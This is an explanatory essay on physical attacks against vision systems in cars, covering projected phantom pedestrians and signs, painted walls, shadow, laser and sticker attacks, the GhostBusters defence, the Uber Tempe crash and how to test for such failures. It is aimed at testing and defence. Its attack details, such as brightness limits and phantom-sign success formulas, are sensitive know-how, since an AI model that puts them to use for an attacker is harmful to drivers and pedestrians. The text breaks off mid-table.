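Software that estimates depth from one image has to rely on cues learned in training, such as the usual height of a person or the way the edges of a road converge. A good picture of a road contains all of these cues. To tell the picture from a real road, the software needs information from movement, a second camera or the surroundings.

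When a car moves forward by $d$, an object at distance $Z$ grows in the image by the factor $Z/(Z-d)$. After the car drives 10 metres, a traffic light that was 33 metres away looks 43% larger, while the moon looks the same size. This is one form of motion parallax, the way near things shift or grow more than far ones as the viewer moves.

Two cameras side by side (stereo) get a similar cue without moving. An object's position differs between their images by $fB/Z$ pixels, where $B$ is the distance between the cameras. If $B$ is 12 cm and $f$ is 1,000 pixels, a real tree 100 metres away shifts by 1.2 pixels, while a tree painted on a wall 30 metres away shifts by 4 pixels, the same as the rest of the wall. The surroundings also help reveal a picture, because a poster has a frame and the person in it isn't standing on the pavement.

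### Depth networks and street art

*The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) shows how much the surroundings can affect a network's depth predictions. The researchers collected 468 photographs of chalk drawings, murals and large advertisements that suggest depth on a flat or gently curved surface, and cropped four closer views from each. In one example, the depth network Depth Anything V2 correctly treated a painted stretch of road as flat when given the whole street scene, but predicted obstacles when given only the painted stretch. All six single-camera networks in the study predicted relief that wasn't there.

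The team's main score measures how sharply the predicted surface bends inside the painted area. On a flat surface, the network's output should change in equal steps from pixel to pixel, as in 4.0, 3.9, 3.8. A sequence such as 4.0, 4.6, 3.8 contains a bend. The score adds up the strongest bends, and was about 861 for the illusions and 54 for a control in which the team had edited the illusion out. The calculation first rescales the depth values in each area, so the score reflects the shape of the false relief but not its height. A braking test has to establish the height, because a car can drive over a 2 cm bump but not a one-metre one.

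A car's camera usually has a wide view, which should help by showing the picture's surroundings, but these can disappear if a lorry blocks part of the scene or the picture fills the road ahead. Correcting the error too crudely is also risky, because a network trained to treat everything on a mural as flat could do the same to a person standing in front of the mural. About 40% of the photographs include real people or objects on or near the painting, and Nguyen and colleagues marked these by hand to exclude them from the painted area.

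Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* that pictures and video screens easily fool single-camera networks, while stereo matching fails on glass and mirrors. Nguyen and colleagues point out that ordinary stereo methods did very well in those experiments on pictures with plenty of texture. A second camera is therefore a good way to check for flat pictures such as murals, but it works poorly on glass such as shop windows.

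That result may not hold at road distances. Nguyen and colleagues report that the real test images in the stereo study, 617 frames from 72 scenes, mostly show table tops and indoor walls. With the two cameras in the example above, a poster at 60 metres shifts by 2.0 pixels between the two images, and a real person 10 metres behind it shifts by 1.7. Vibration or a slight misalignment could hide that difference.

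### Posters and projected figures

Advertisements have already fooled systems in use. In November 2018 a camera system in the Chinese city of Ningbo, which publicly displayed the faces of jaywalkers, wrongly identified the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu as one after recognising her face in an advertisement on a passing bus. That error was embarrassing but harmless, whereas a car that mistakes a picture for a person may brake.

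In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) projected an image of a pedestrian on to a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car treated the figure as a real obstacle and braked by itself to 14 mph (23 km/h). Its radar and ultrasonic sensors had nothing solid to detect, so the team suspects a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the camera alone can trigger the brakes.

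Nassi and colleagues also measured how long a projected sign has to last for a car to recognise it. On a screen 2 metres in front of the car, they showed a stop sign for between one and 24 frames of a 24-frame-per-second video. The car recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. The team then put a 42-inch television on a closed campus road to stand in for a digital billboard. It played a McDonald's advertisement with a stop sign hidden in one corner for half a second, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the road. The shortest successful sign they report lasted 125 milliseconds. Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns drivers, gave false notifications for projected signs.

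Such an attack takes little skill and no knowledge of the model. The equipment costs a few hundred dollars, and the picture leaves no trace once the projector is off. But the braking results come from demonstrations on closed roads and don't include a success rate per encounter. The cars also used hardware that Tesla has since replaced, so although the experiment is a good template for a test, it is poor evidence about a current model.

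An attacker could use a printed advertisement instead of a projector. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attacker who breaks into an advertising company's network and hides a road sign in the artwork before printing. The poster then appears on a bus or billboard that the company has paid for, so the attacker never has to visit the site. A system in the car that only warns the driver would probably give a false alarm, while one that controls the speed might brake or swerve.

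*Ghost Attack* (2026) applies the idea to face recognition, using a 19th-century stage illusion that makes an image appear in free space. The attacker therefore doesn't have to project anything onto the face of the person they want to impersonate.

### A detector for projected signs

Nassi and colleagues also built a defence, GhostBusters, which checks each road sign after the ordinary detector has found it. Four small neural networks examine different properties:

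- **Context.** The network receives the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there. A signpost is plausible and the middle of a tree isn't.
- **Surface.** It receives the sign in full colour and looks for bricks or leaves showing through.
- **Light.** It receives only the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign tends to glow more than a painted one.
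- **Depth.** It receives the movement of each part of the picture between frames, which differs between near and far objects.

A fifth network combines their internal outputs, not just their final classifications, and decides whether the sign is real. The team trained the system on dashcam images from night drives through a city and drives past signs projected on nine surfaces. On 5,108 test images, it detected 99.4% of the projected signs at a setting where it rejected no real ones. A single network trained for the same task detected 97.6%. When used to check the output of seven road-sign detectors, GhostBusters cut the average attack success rate from about 90% to below 1%. It takes 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card.

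The test produced no false rejections, but if half of its images showed real signs, the 95% upper bound on the false rejection rate would still be about 0.12%. At that rate, a car that passes 500 signs a day could reject a real one every two days, and if that were a stop sign, the car would miss it. Even that bound is optimistic, because several images may show the same sign. The test images also came from the same two collections as the training images, so the test doesn't measure how well the system handles a new kind of surface.

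A larger limitation is that GhostBusters was trained only on road signs, so it wasn't trained to reject the projected pedestrian that made the Tesla brake. The depth check might be more useful for pedestrians than for signs, since a real person is solid and a real sign is as flat as its projection. The context check might be less useful, because pedestrians appear in more places than signs do. The light check won't catch a paper poster, which doesn't glow.

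A tester can compare how the system responds to a life-size poster, a projected figure and a physical dummy by presenting each at the same spot. The log should record detection boxes, object tracks and braking separately. In some runs, the dummy should stand directly in front of the poster, to check that the system hasn't learned to ignore people near advertisements.

### Paintings that stand up from the road

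Street artists can make a flat drawing look upright by stretching it along the ground. Suppose a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and the artist wants it to record a child 0.9 metres tall standing 10 metres away. The line of sight over the child's head meets the road at

$$x = \frac{10 \times 1.4}{1.4 - 0.9} = 28 \text{ metres},$$

so the drawing has to run from 10 to 28 metres. If the car moves 5 metres closer, the ends of the drawing are 5 and 23 metres away. A camera that still takes the figure for an upright child would now put its height at 1.10 metres. Real children don't grow by 20 cm in half a second, so software that compares frames could detect the trick. An adult is harder to draw this way. Anyone taller than the camera reaches above the horizon in the image, and a flat road always stays below it.

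*PHANTOM* (2025) turned such drawings into an attack on vehicle detectors and tested it in the driving simulator CARLA at speeds of 20 to 50 mph (32 to 80 km/h). In sunny and cloudy conditions, the attack success rate reached 100% at distances of 7 to 8 metres. In the evening and at night, it was 50% to 100% at 4 to 7 metres.

At 80 km/h, a car covers the 7.5-metre range in about a third of a second, which leaves little time for the drawing to cause anything other than sudden braking. The main danger is a collision from behind, so the test should include a following car. The paper attributes success at low speed to the many frames in which the illusion can develop, and success at high speed to the lack of time to verify it. Together, these explanations would fit almost any result, which makes them hard to test. To find out which is true, a team could hold the speed constant and change only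 the frame rate.

### The painted wall

In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, blocked a road with a foam wall painted to look like the road and landscape behind it. He then drove a Tesla Model Y at it on Autopilot, and the car went through the wall without slowing down. A Lexus with lidar stopped for the wall and avoided a collision in all six of Rober's tests, according to Guide Auto's *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober*. The Tesla also failed in fog and in heavy rain, which are much more common hazards.

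Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot rather than the more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD). They also pointed to signs of multiple takes and the presence of a vehicle from the lidar company Luminar. A blog reader defended the test because many older Teslas are still on the road. The blogger, brad (2025), replied that nobody should expect Autopilot to handle such a wall, and that Rober should have compared it with the state of the art. A test of an old system is relevant to the people who drive it, but it can't establish what cameras are capable of.

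Some critics claimed that Autopilot hadn't been on. According to Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash*, Rober's raw footage shows the car at about 40 mph (64 km/h) with Autopilot engaged until a fraction of a second before impact. According to NDTV, Rober said that it disengaged 17 frames before the car hit the wall, that he didn't know why, and that his feet weren't touching the pedals. At 30 frames per second, 17 frames is 0.57 seconds, or about 10 metres of travel. The car would have needed 16 metres to stop even if it had braked at 1 g, so the disengagement came too late to have caused the crash. The car's automatic emergency braking didn't activate either.

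About a week later, another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with FSD engaged. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes the results.

| | Model Y | Cybertruck |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and cameras | Hardware 3 | Hardware 4, with more detailed cameras |
| FSD version | 12.5.4.2 | 13.2.8 |
| Result | Failed to detect the wall in several runs, and Paul had to brake | Stopped by itself in several runs |

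According to Futurism, Paul says that as he crept forward, the Model Y began to detect its own shadow on the wall, and that it detected the wall itself only when it was almost touching it. This answers the objection about Autopilot, at least for that version of FSD. Version 12.6 was already available for the same hardware, though Dnistran doubts it would have made much difference.

The Cybertruck's success is harder to interpret because it had different cameras, a different computer and newer software. MotorBiscuit adds that the Cybertruck drove in the evening, towards a wall painted in daylight colours. A bright blue sky against a dusky one could have made the wall much easier to notice. To separate these possible causes, Paul would have needed to test the Model Y in the evening and the Cybertruck in full daylight. The result is still somewhat at odds with the warning in *Ghost Attack* that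 higher-resolution sensors become easier to deceive if they lack proper defences.

Software could have stopped the first car in time by measuring how fast the scene grew in the camera image. At 64 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop. In the half-second before it must brake, it moves from 36 to 27 metres from the wall, and everything painted on the wall grows by a third in the image. Real hills 500 metres away would grow by only 2%. The crash therefore exposed a weakness in that system rather than a limit of all camera-only systems.

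A proper test would add a plain grey wall of the same size. If the car doesn't stop for that either, the problem is with walls in general rather than the painting. The test should also show the painted wall with a sky that doesn't match the real one, with its edges visible, and from slightly outside the viewpoint it was painted for. None of the published runs used a 2026 version of FSD.

The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) classifies Rober's crash as an AI hazard, not an incident, because it damaged only a test object. That seems fair. Few drivers will come across a painted wall, but a mural on an underpass or a landscape on the back of a lorry has some of the same features.

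### Light on road signs

Light can also make a system miss or misread a real object. The evidence for this comes mainly from road signs, because none of the eight light-based attacks in the survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues targets the detection of people or vehicles.

In *SLAP* (2021), Lovisotto and colleagues projected a computed pattern onto a stop sign. In dim surroundings, the pattern caused errors in up to 99% of cases across a range of distances and angles. The attacker can switch it on for one car and off for the next, which a sticker doesn't allow.

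Daylight limits the method. A projector that puts 1,000 lumens on a sign of half a square metre adds 2,000 lux. The effect on the sign's brightness depends on the ambient light:

| Ambient light | Increase in brightness where the projector shines |
|---|---|
| Street lighting, 20 lux | 100 times the original brightness |
| Dull late afternoon, 2,000 lux | 100% |
| Overcast noon, 10,000 lux | 20% |
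| Direct sun, 100,000 lux | 2% |

If a pattern has to raise the sign's brightness by at least half, an attack with this projector stops working at about 4,000 lux. These figures are illustrative, and a tester should find the real limit by repeating the attack from noon until dark on an overcast day, with a light meter beside the sign. Headlamps also light the sign, so the limit changes as the car approaches.

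Shadows need the opposite conditions. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong and colleagues (2022) computed the shape and position of a shadow that would make a classifier misread a road sign. Simulated shadows fooled the classifier on 98% and 90% of the signs in two standard image collections. Real shadows fooled it more than 95% of the time when a moving camera filmed the signs.

A shadow attack fails under thick cloud, because the light then comes from the whole sky and a small card casts no clear shadow. The sun's width also blurs a shadow's edges, by about 1 cm for every metre between the card and the sign. A card 2 metres away casts a fairly sharp shadow, but the shadow of a branch 20 metres away has a blurred edge nearly 20 cm wide. The sun also moves a quarter of a degree per minute, which shifts the card's shadow by 5 cm in about six minutes, so the attacker has only a few good minutes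 on a sunny day. But poles and branches cast shadows on signs every day, so a team should include them among its accidental hazards.

Drivers could notice a projected pattern and might notice an odd shadow, but they can't see infrared light, which some cameras record. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato and colleagues (2024) pointed an infrared laser at road signs and photographed the reflection with four such cameras. The attack success rate was up to 100% indoors with nothing moving, and at least 80.5% outdoors from a moving vehicle.

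Sunlight also contains infrared, so the laser has less effect in bright daylight. Half a watt of laser light spread over a spot 10 cm wide delivers about 64 watts per square metre. Full sun delivers roughly 700 watts per square metre in the range that a silicon camera can record, and a heavily overcast sky perhaps a tenth of that. The laser would therefore nearly double the light on the spot under heavy cloud but add only 9% in full sun, before allowing for the camera's weaker response to infrared. A filter that blocks infrared prevents the attack at any time of day, so the first step in testing is to check whether the product's camera has one. Some cameras are built without the filter so that they work better at night.

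All three studies tested models that recognise signs, not complete cars. They show that light can make a sign unreadable to a network, but not that a car would drive through a junction as a result.

### Do networks share human illusions?

Human vision also makes systematic errors. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025) includes the Ponzo illusion, in which two identical bars lie between converging lines like railway tracks. The bar near the narrow end looks longer because the lines suggest that it is further away. People can misjudge depth for much the same reason as a single-camera network, since both interpret a flat image using assumptions that are usually correct.

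A network that makes the same error as people doesn't necessarily work the same way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make a line look shorter and arrow tails make it look longer. Zeman and colleagues (2013) trained an image classifier loosely modelled on the visual system to sort lines into long and short, and it made errors similar to those people make. But its training images contained no natural scenes, so it can't have learned the error from perspective, which is one of the standard explanations of the human illusion.

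Rotating Snakes is a still picture of coloured rings that appear to turn. Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, trained a network called PredNet to predict the next frame of videos filmed from a walking person's viewpoint. When they gave it the picture, its predicted frames contained rotation, but they contained none when they gave it a version that looks static to people. The finding seemed to support the theory that the brain also works by constantly predicting its input.

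Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) repeated the experiment and got the same result with the original network. They then trained ten more copies of PredNet on the same videos. The copies varied widely in whether they predicted any rotation, and none predicted it for a grey version of the picture, which people still see as moving. A single network's human-like error is therefore weak evidence about networks in general. For testers, the result also suggests that two copies of a detector with the same design and training data may fail on different pictures.

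None of these experiments involved a car or a weapon. Misjudging the length of a line by a few per cent would hardly matter in a braking system, and PredNet's illusory rotation came from a picture rarely found on roads.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models use words to answer questions about images. Illusions are an awkward test for them because the famous ones appear on thousands of web pages with the correct answer. A model may reply that the two Ponzo bars are equal in length because it has recognised the picture, without comparing the bars.

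Ullman (2024) used this in *The Illusion-Illusion*. He altered well-known illusions so that they were no longer illusions, for instance by making an apparent difference real and obvious, and asked several leading models about them. Many of the models still described an illusion, whereas people shown a plainly longer line don't say that it only looks longer.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in everyday images. The team made small changes to familiar things, such as adding a fourth stripe to a three-stripe logo, and asked models to count. Across seven kinds of picture, including optical illusions, the models were right only 17% of the time on average. They tended to give the familiar version's number.

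These are results for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do much better. They shouldn't be taken as a description of what models in late 2026 can or can't do. Anyone who plans to use one for driving or targeting can check quickly, with fresh pictures that no website contains:

| Picture | Correct answer | A model that recites the known answer | A model with the human error |
|---|---|---|---|
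| Equal bars, converging lines | Equal | Right | Wrong |
| Upper bar 20% longer, converging lines | Upper is longer | Wrong | Right |
| Lower bar slightly longer, converging lines | Lower is longer | Wrong | Often wrong |
| Equal bars, no lines | Equal | Probably right | Right |

A model that never compared the bars would get full marks on a test with only the first row. In road scenes, a model that reports what is usually there could likewise describe a green light when the light is broken, or an empty hard shoulder when someone is lying on it. A tester should pair each ordinary scene with a copy that has one important detail changed, and count the model as correct only if it gets both right. These paired tests are more relevant to driving than any illusion, but only for systems that use such a model to make decisions.

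### Adversarial changes that affect people

The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that people's answers stay the same. Two experiments suggest that this isn't quite true.

Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed changes that fooled ten image classifiers at once, after adding a stage that imitated the blur of the human eye. People saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a mask of random patterns, and had to choose between two classes such as "snake" and "spider". In one condition, the original photograph showed neither, and people chose the class that the attack aimed at more often than chance would explain. As a control, the team turned the changes upside down before adding them, which kept the amount of disturbance the same. Those pictures didn't mislead people in the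 same way, so poorer image quality alone doesn't explain the effect.

The effect might have depended on the short exposure, so Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, let people look for as long as they liked. The team showed them two copies of the same photograph, each altered towards a different class, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph contained no cat. People picked the copy altered towards "cat" slightly but reliably more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

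These effects are real but small, and they come from forced choices. Participants in the second experiment could choose an answer without believing that a vase was a cat. The changes were also digital, and a difference of 2 steps would disappear in printing, fog or video compression. So there is no evidence yet that such a pattern on a lorry could make a drone operator mistake it for a launcher. The experiments do weaken the common assumption that a person who checks a model's output makes errors fully independent of the model's. An operator who has half a second per image works under conditions closer to the first experiment than to an unhurried look, which is another reason to test human approval at the operators' normal pace.

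## Checking whether a fooled detector makes the whole system fail

Most of the success rates so far count single frames, but a car's tracker can bridge short gaps between detections. Its planner may also use radar or a map, and its controller smooths out sudden commands. A drone that is already following a truck can keep following it when the detector misses it for a few frames. These later stages can compensate for a detector's mistakes, but they can also cause an accident even when the detector has found the object in good time.

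*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) was the first to measure whether attacks that hide objects from a detector also make the whole system fail, using three attacks and four detectors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) summarises its finding that attacks that made detectors miss objects more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect the car once the test included tracking, planning and control.

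### Hiding traffic signs from production cars

Some of the same researchers then tested four commercially available cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The cars, all models from 2023 and 2024, recognise traffic signs and display them to the driver. To protect the makers, the researchers call the cars C1 to C4 and say only that they are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognised stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised speed limits, and C2 recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

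The team had no access to the cars' software, so it rebuilt three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE), used each to compute stickers on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the stickers transferring to the cars. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun, starting about 50 metres from the sign. Each trial was one encounter with the sign, and an attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

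| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | C2, stop sign | The other four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 3 runs (from Faster R-CNN), 0 of 3 (from YOLOv5) | 0 of 24 runs |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 3 runs (from YOLOv5), 0 of 3 (from Faster R-CNN) | 0 of 24 runs |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 24 runs |

The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, so the overall attack success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The published rates also didn't predict which attack would work. FTE, which had the highest published rate and had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, failed every time. One of the two successes came from RP2, which had the lowest.

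The 6.67% figure understates the risk for someone who drives a C2. Two of the six stop-sign stickers worked on that car in every run, and an attacker needs only one that works. The team did 42 runs on each car in a little over two hours, so an attacker with a C2 could have tried each sticker three times in about an hour.

With only three runs per combination, a sticker that failed in all three could still work in up to 63% of encounters, and one that succeeded in all three could work in as few as 37%. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably have given the same results, since the car has many chances to detect the sign on each approach. That is plausible, but only more runs could confirm it. They also point out that the light would change during a longer series.

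### How cars store a sign they have detected

The team suspected that the cars' memory was protecting them. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and removed the sign. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 still acted on the missing sign in every run. A typical tracker drops a lost object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. It suits signs because they don't move, and a new speed limit applies only once the car has passed the sign.

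Memorisation makes hiding a sign much harder and faking one much easier. Let $p$ be the chance that an attack succeeds at one detection moment, meaning a moment at which the car could detect and store a sign, and let $n$ be the number of such moments during the approach. If the moments are independent, a hiding attack has to succeed at all of them, while a phantom sign has to succeed only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{phantom}} = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

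If an encounter has 20 independent moments and a hiding attack must work at every one, an attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds in only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of encounters. A phantom sign has to work only once, so one that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. This may partly explain why a stop sign shown for a fraction of a second in a video advertisement could stop a Tesla.

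Real frames aren't independent, because neighbouring frames show almost the same view of the sign in the same light. If all 20 moments always succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would work in 90% of encounters and the phantom in 10%. If they behaved like four independent groups, the figures would be 66% and 34%. Correlation therefore makes hiding a sign easier and faking one harder. A team that puts the raw number of frames into the formula will underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed.

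Success also varies with distance. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the approach into $k$ segments and measure the success rate $f_i$ of hiding and $g_i$ of faking in each. If the car normally detects the sign from distance $d$, drives at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to store a sign, it has $n = d/(vt)$ detection moments, or $n/k$ per segment. The encounter rates are then

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} f_i^{\,n/k}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1-g_i)^{n/k}.$$

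They printed the attacks, measured the segment rates outdoors on public detectors, and recalculated the success of hiding a stop sign.

| Attack | Average over frames | With memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of the three, transferred to six other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |

An average over frames can overstate how well an attack hides a sign from a car that stores the signs it detects. RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would almost certainly detect and store it. The average can also understate the success of phantom signs, because the car stores those too once it detects them. In the white-box test, SIB's hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as its phantom sign, but with memorisation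 the phantom succeeded in 87.6% of encounters and the hiding attack in 45.1%.

These encounter rates are calculated, and they depend heavily on the storage time $t$. At 30 mph (48 km/h), RP2's success rate under the formula is 15% if $t$ is one second and 2% if it is half a second. The parked-car tests show only that one second is long enough, so the team averaged over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second.

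Memorisation also can't explain all the results on the cars. C1 didn't store signs but still resisted every sticker, and the only car the stickers fooled did store them. A simpler explanation for many of the failed attacks is that the stickers didn't transfer to the cars' detectors.

### What a more determined attacker could try

The low speed of the runs may have favoured the cars. At 5 mph a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 3.7 seconds at 30 mph. With a storage time of one second and $p = 0.9$, the independent formula gives a hiding attack a 9% chance of success at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph.

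The attackers in this study also couldn't learn from their failures, but someone who owns the same car could try a sticker, watch the display, change the sticker and try again. The team didn't test phantom signs on the four cars either, although its analysis suggests they would be the easier attack.

The results apply to the software in use at the time. Wang and colleagues informed all the manufacturers, so an update may since have fixed C2. Updates may also have introduced new weaknesses in other models. They estimate that their findings cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only four brands, with one model from each, and a brand's other models may use different cameras.

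Other functions may behave differently. The test measured what appeared on a display, not whether the car stopped. Pedestrian AEB can't store a person in the same way, because a pedestrian may have moved on by the time the car arrives. Continuing to brake for someone who had stepped back on to the pavement would itself be phantom braking.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had tried to deceive the car, and its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software did between detection and impact.

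| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
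| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her tracking history, so it kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or about to travel along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

By the time the software recognised the danger, it was too late to stop within its own braking limits. From about 45 mph (72 km/h), the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds. With 1.2 seconds left, the software delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

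The lost history was only part of the cause. The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

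Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

Storing earlier detections made sign recognition steadier, and discarding them made Uber's path prediction worse. But a car that stores the signs it detects will also store phantom signs. Keeping an object's track after its class changes is less risky, because the sensors are still detecting something at that position.

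The Uber car would have passed a test that only checked whether its sensors had detected an object. Testers should therefore count how often an object's class changes during each encounter and check whether the system keeps the object's predicted path when the class changes. A printed pattern that makes a person's label flicker between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" might be much more dangerous in some cars than in others.

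### Tests of complete driving software in 2025 and 2026

Complete systems need a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what its camera records next. *AD²* (2026) notes that very little research has tested attacks on end-to-end driving software this way.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator without changing the programs' code. Adversarial patches on the road stopped the car in tests of all three programs. With the program the team examined most closely, a patch of random noise didn't stop the car.

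Steering attacks were much less successful. The patches changed the direction that the neural network chose, but the car stayed in its lane. In two of the programs, a rule overrides the chosen direction if it differs too much from the direction to the next GPS point on the route. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off, the patch steered the car out of its lane in one program but still failed in the other, probably because of the controller that turns the planned path into steering commands. The GPS rule checks only the car's direction, so it doesn't protect against a needless stop.

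The team turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, so the attacks would be harder with printed patches. The three programs date from 2021 and 2022, and as far as the researchers know, no deployed car uses them.

*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) used pedestrians to create a phantom stop sign. The researchers hid a computed pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put it on the shirts of simulated pedestrians near a junction. One person wearing the whole picture never stopped the car in ten runs, whether standing or walking. Two people wearing half each also failed to stop it when they stood still. When they walked beside the car and kept the pattern in view, the car stopped in five of ten runs.

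The controls weaken this result considerably. With the same two people walking, the car stopped in three of ten runs for an ordinary camellia and one of ten for plain shirts, compared with five of ten for the computed pattern. If the pattern added nothing to the flower, chance would still produce a gap of five to three or larger about a third of the time. The pattern had seemed essential on the model used to compute it, where it succeeded 32.57% of the time, compared with 0.66% for the plain flower. The experiment is better evidence that an attack has to stay in view than that the computed pattern helped.

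*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting a pedestrian as hidden only if no detection box overlaps them at all. Against Faster R-CNN, an earlier patch called T-SEA lowered average precision to 53.4, compared with 82.5 for a random patch. By the stricter measure, T-SEA succeeded in 26.0% of images, barely more than the random patch's 23.1%.

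Cao and colleagues also filmed from a car approaching a standing person at about 7 km/h. The person wore each patch on a sheet of A4 paper, and the team measured the longest unbroken time without a detection. This was between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds for three older patches and 2.30 seconds for the team's own.

That gap began only when the car was less than about 4 metres away. At 50 km/h, a car covers 4 metres in 0.3 seconds and needs about 16 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², so it should already have been braking for a person it had detected earlier. The patch might matter for a car moving slowly through a car park. But the detectors ran on recorded video, with no tracker or brakes, so the test doesn't show that any car would have hit the person.

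### Moving from images to the road

Each step from testing on images towards testing on the road adds another part of the system and makes a trial more expensive. A team can screen thousands of patterns on images but perhaps only a few on a track.

| Step | What it adds | Main cost or limit | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | A wide search for the worst pattern | Computing time; no movement or memory | Misses per frame, compared with controls |
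| Filmed approaches | The real print, the product's camera and the tracker | Days of filming; the car can't react | Longest gap and class changes per encounter |
| Closed-loop simulator | Planning, braking and their effect on later frames | Building the scenes; approximate light and materials | Collisions or false stops per encounter |
| Hardware in the loop | The product's own computer and its delays | A test bench and the maker's help | The same, with reaction times |
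| Test track | The complete car in real light | Several minutes per run, soft targets and steady weather | The same, with impact speeds |
| Public road | Ordinary traffic and hazards nobody planned | Very long distances; no planted attacks | False braking per kilometre, and misses found in the logs |

*MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that links the middle steps. The platform can test the driving software alone, then with real hardware, then with a real vehicle. It includes ten physical attacks. Wong and colleagues mention Apollo and Autoware as more realistic platforms than CARLA, but using them usually requires building a custom driving system first.

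The team should test a few of the weaker patterns on the track along with the strongest, because the ranking can change. If Wang and colleagues had selected attacks by published transfer rates, they would have dropped RP2 first of the three sign attacks.

Track time limits how much the team can claim. At three minutes per run, the 299 encounters without a failure needed to claim a failure rate below 1% take about 15 hours for a single condition. Driving on public roads can't make up for limited track time when the hazard is rare. Uber's test cars, for example, had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

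A report on an encounter test should state where each encounter begins and ends, the speed, the light, the software version and what counts as a failure. It should also state how many encounters reached each stage of the failure, as in this invented example of 60 encounters with a jacket bearing a computed pattern and 60 with a scrambled copy of it.

| What happened | Computed pattern | Scrambled pattern |
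|---|---|---|
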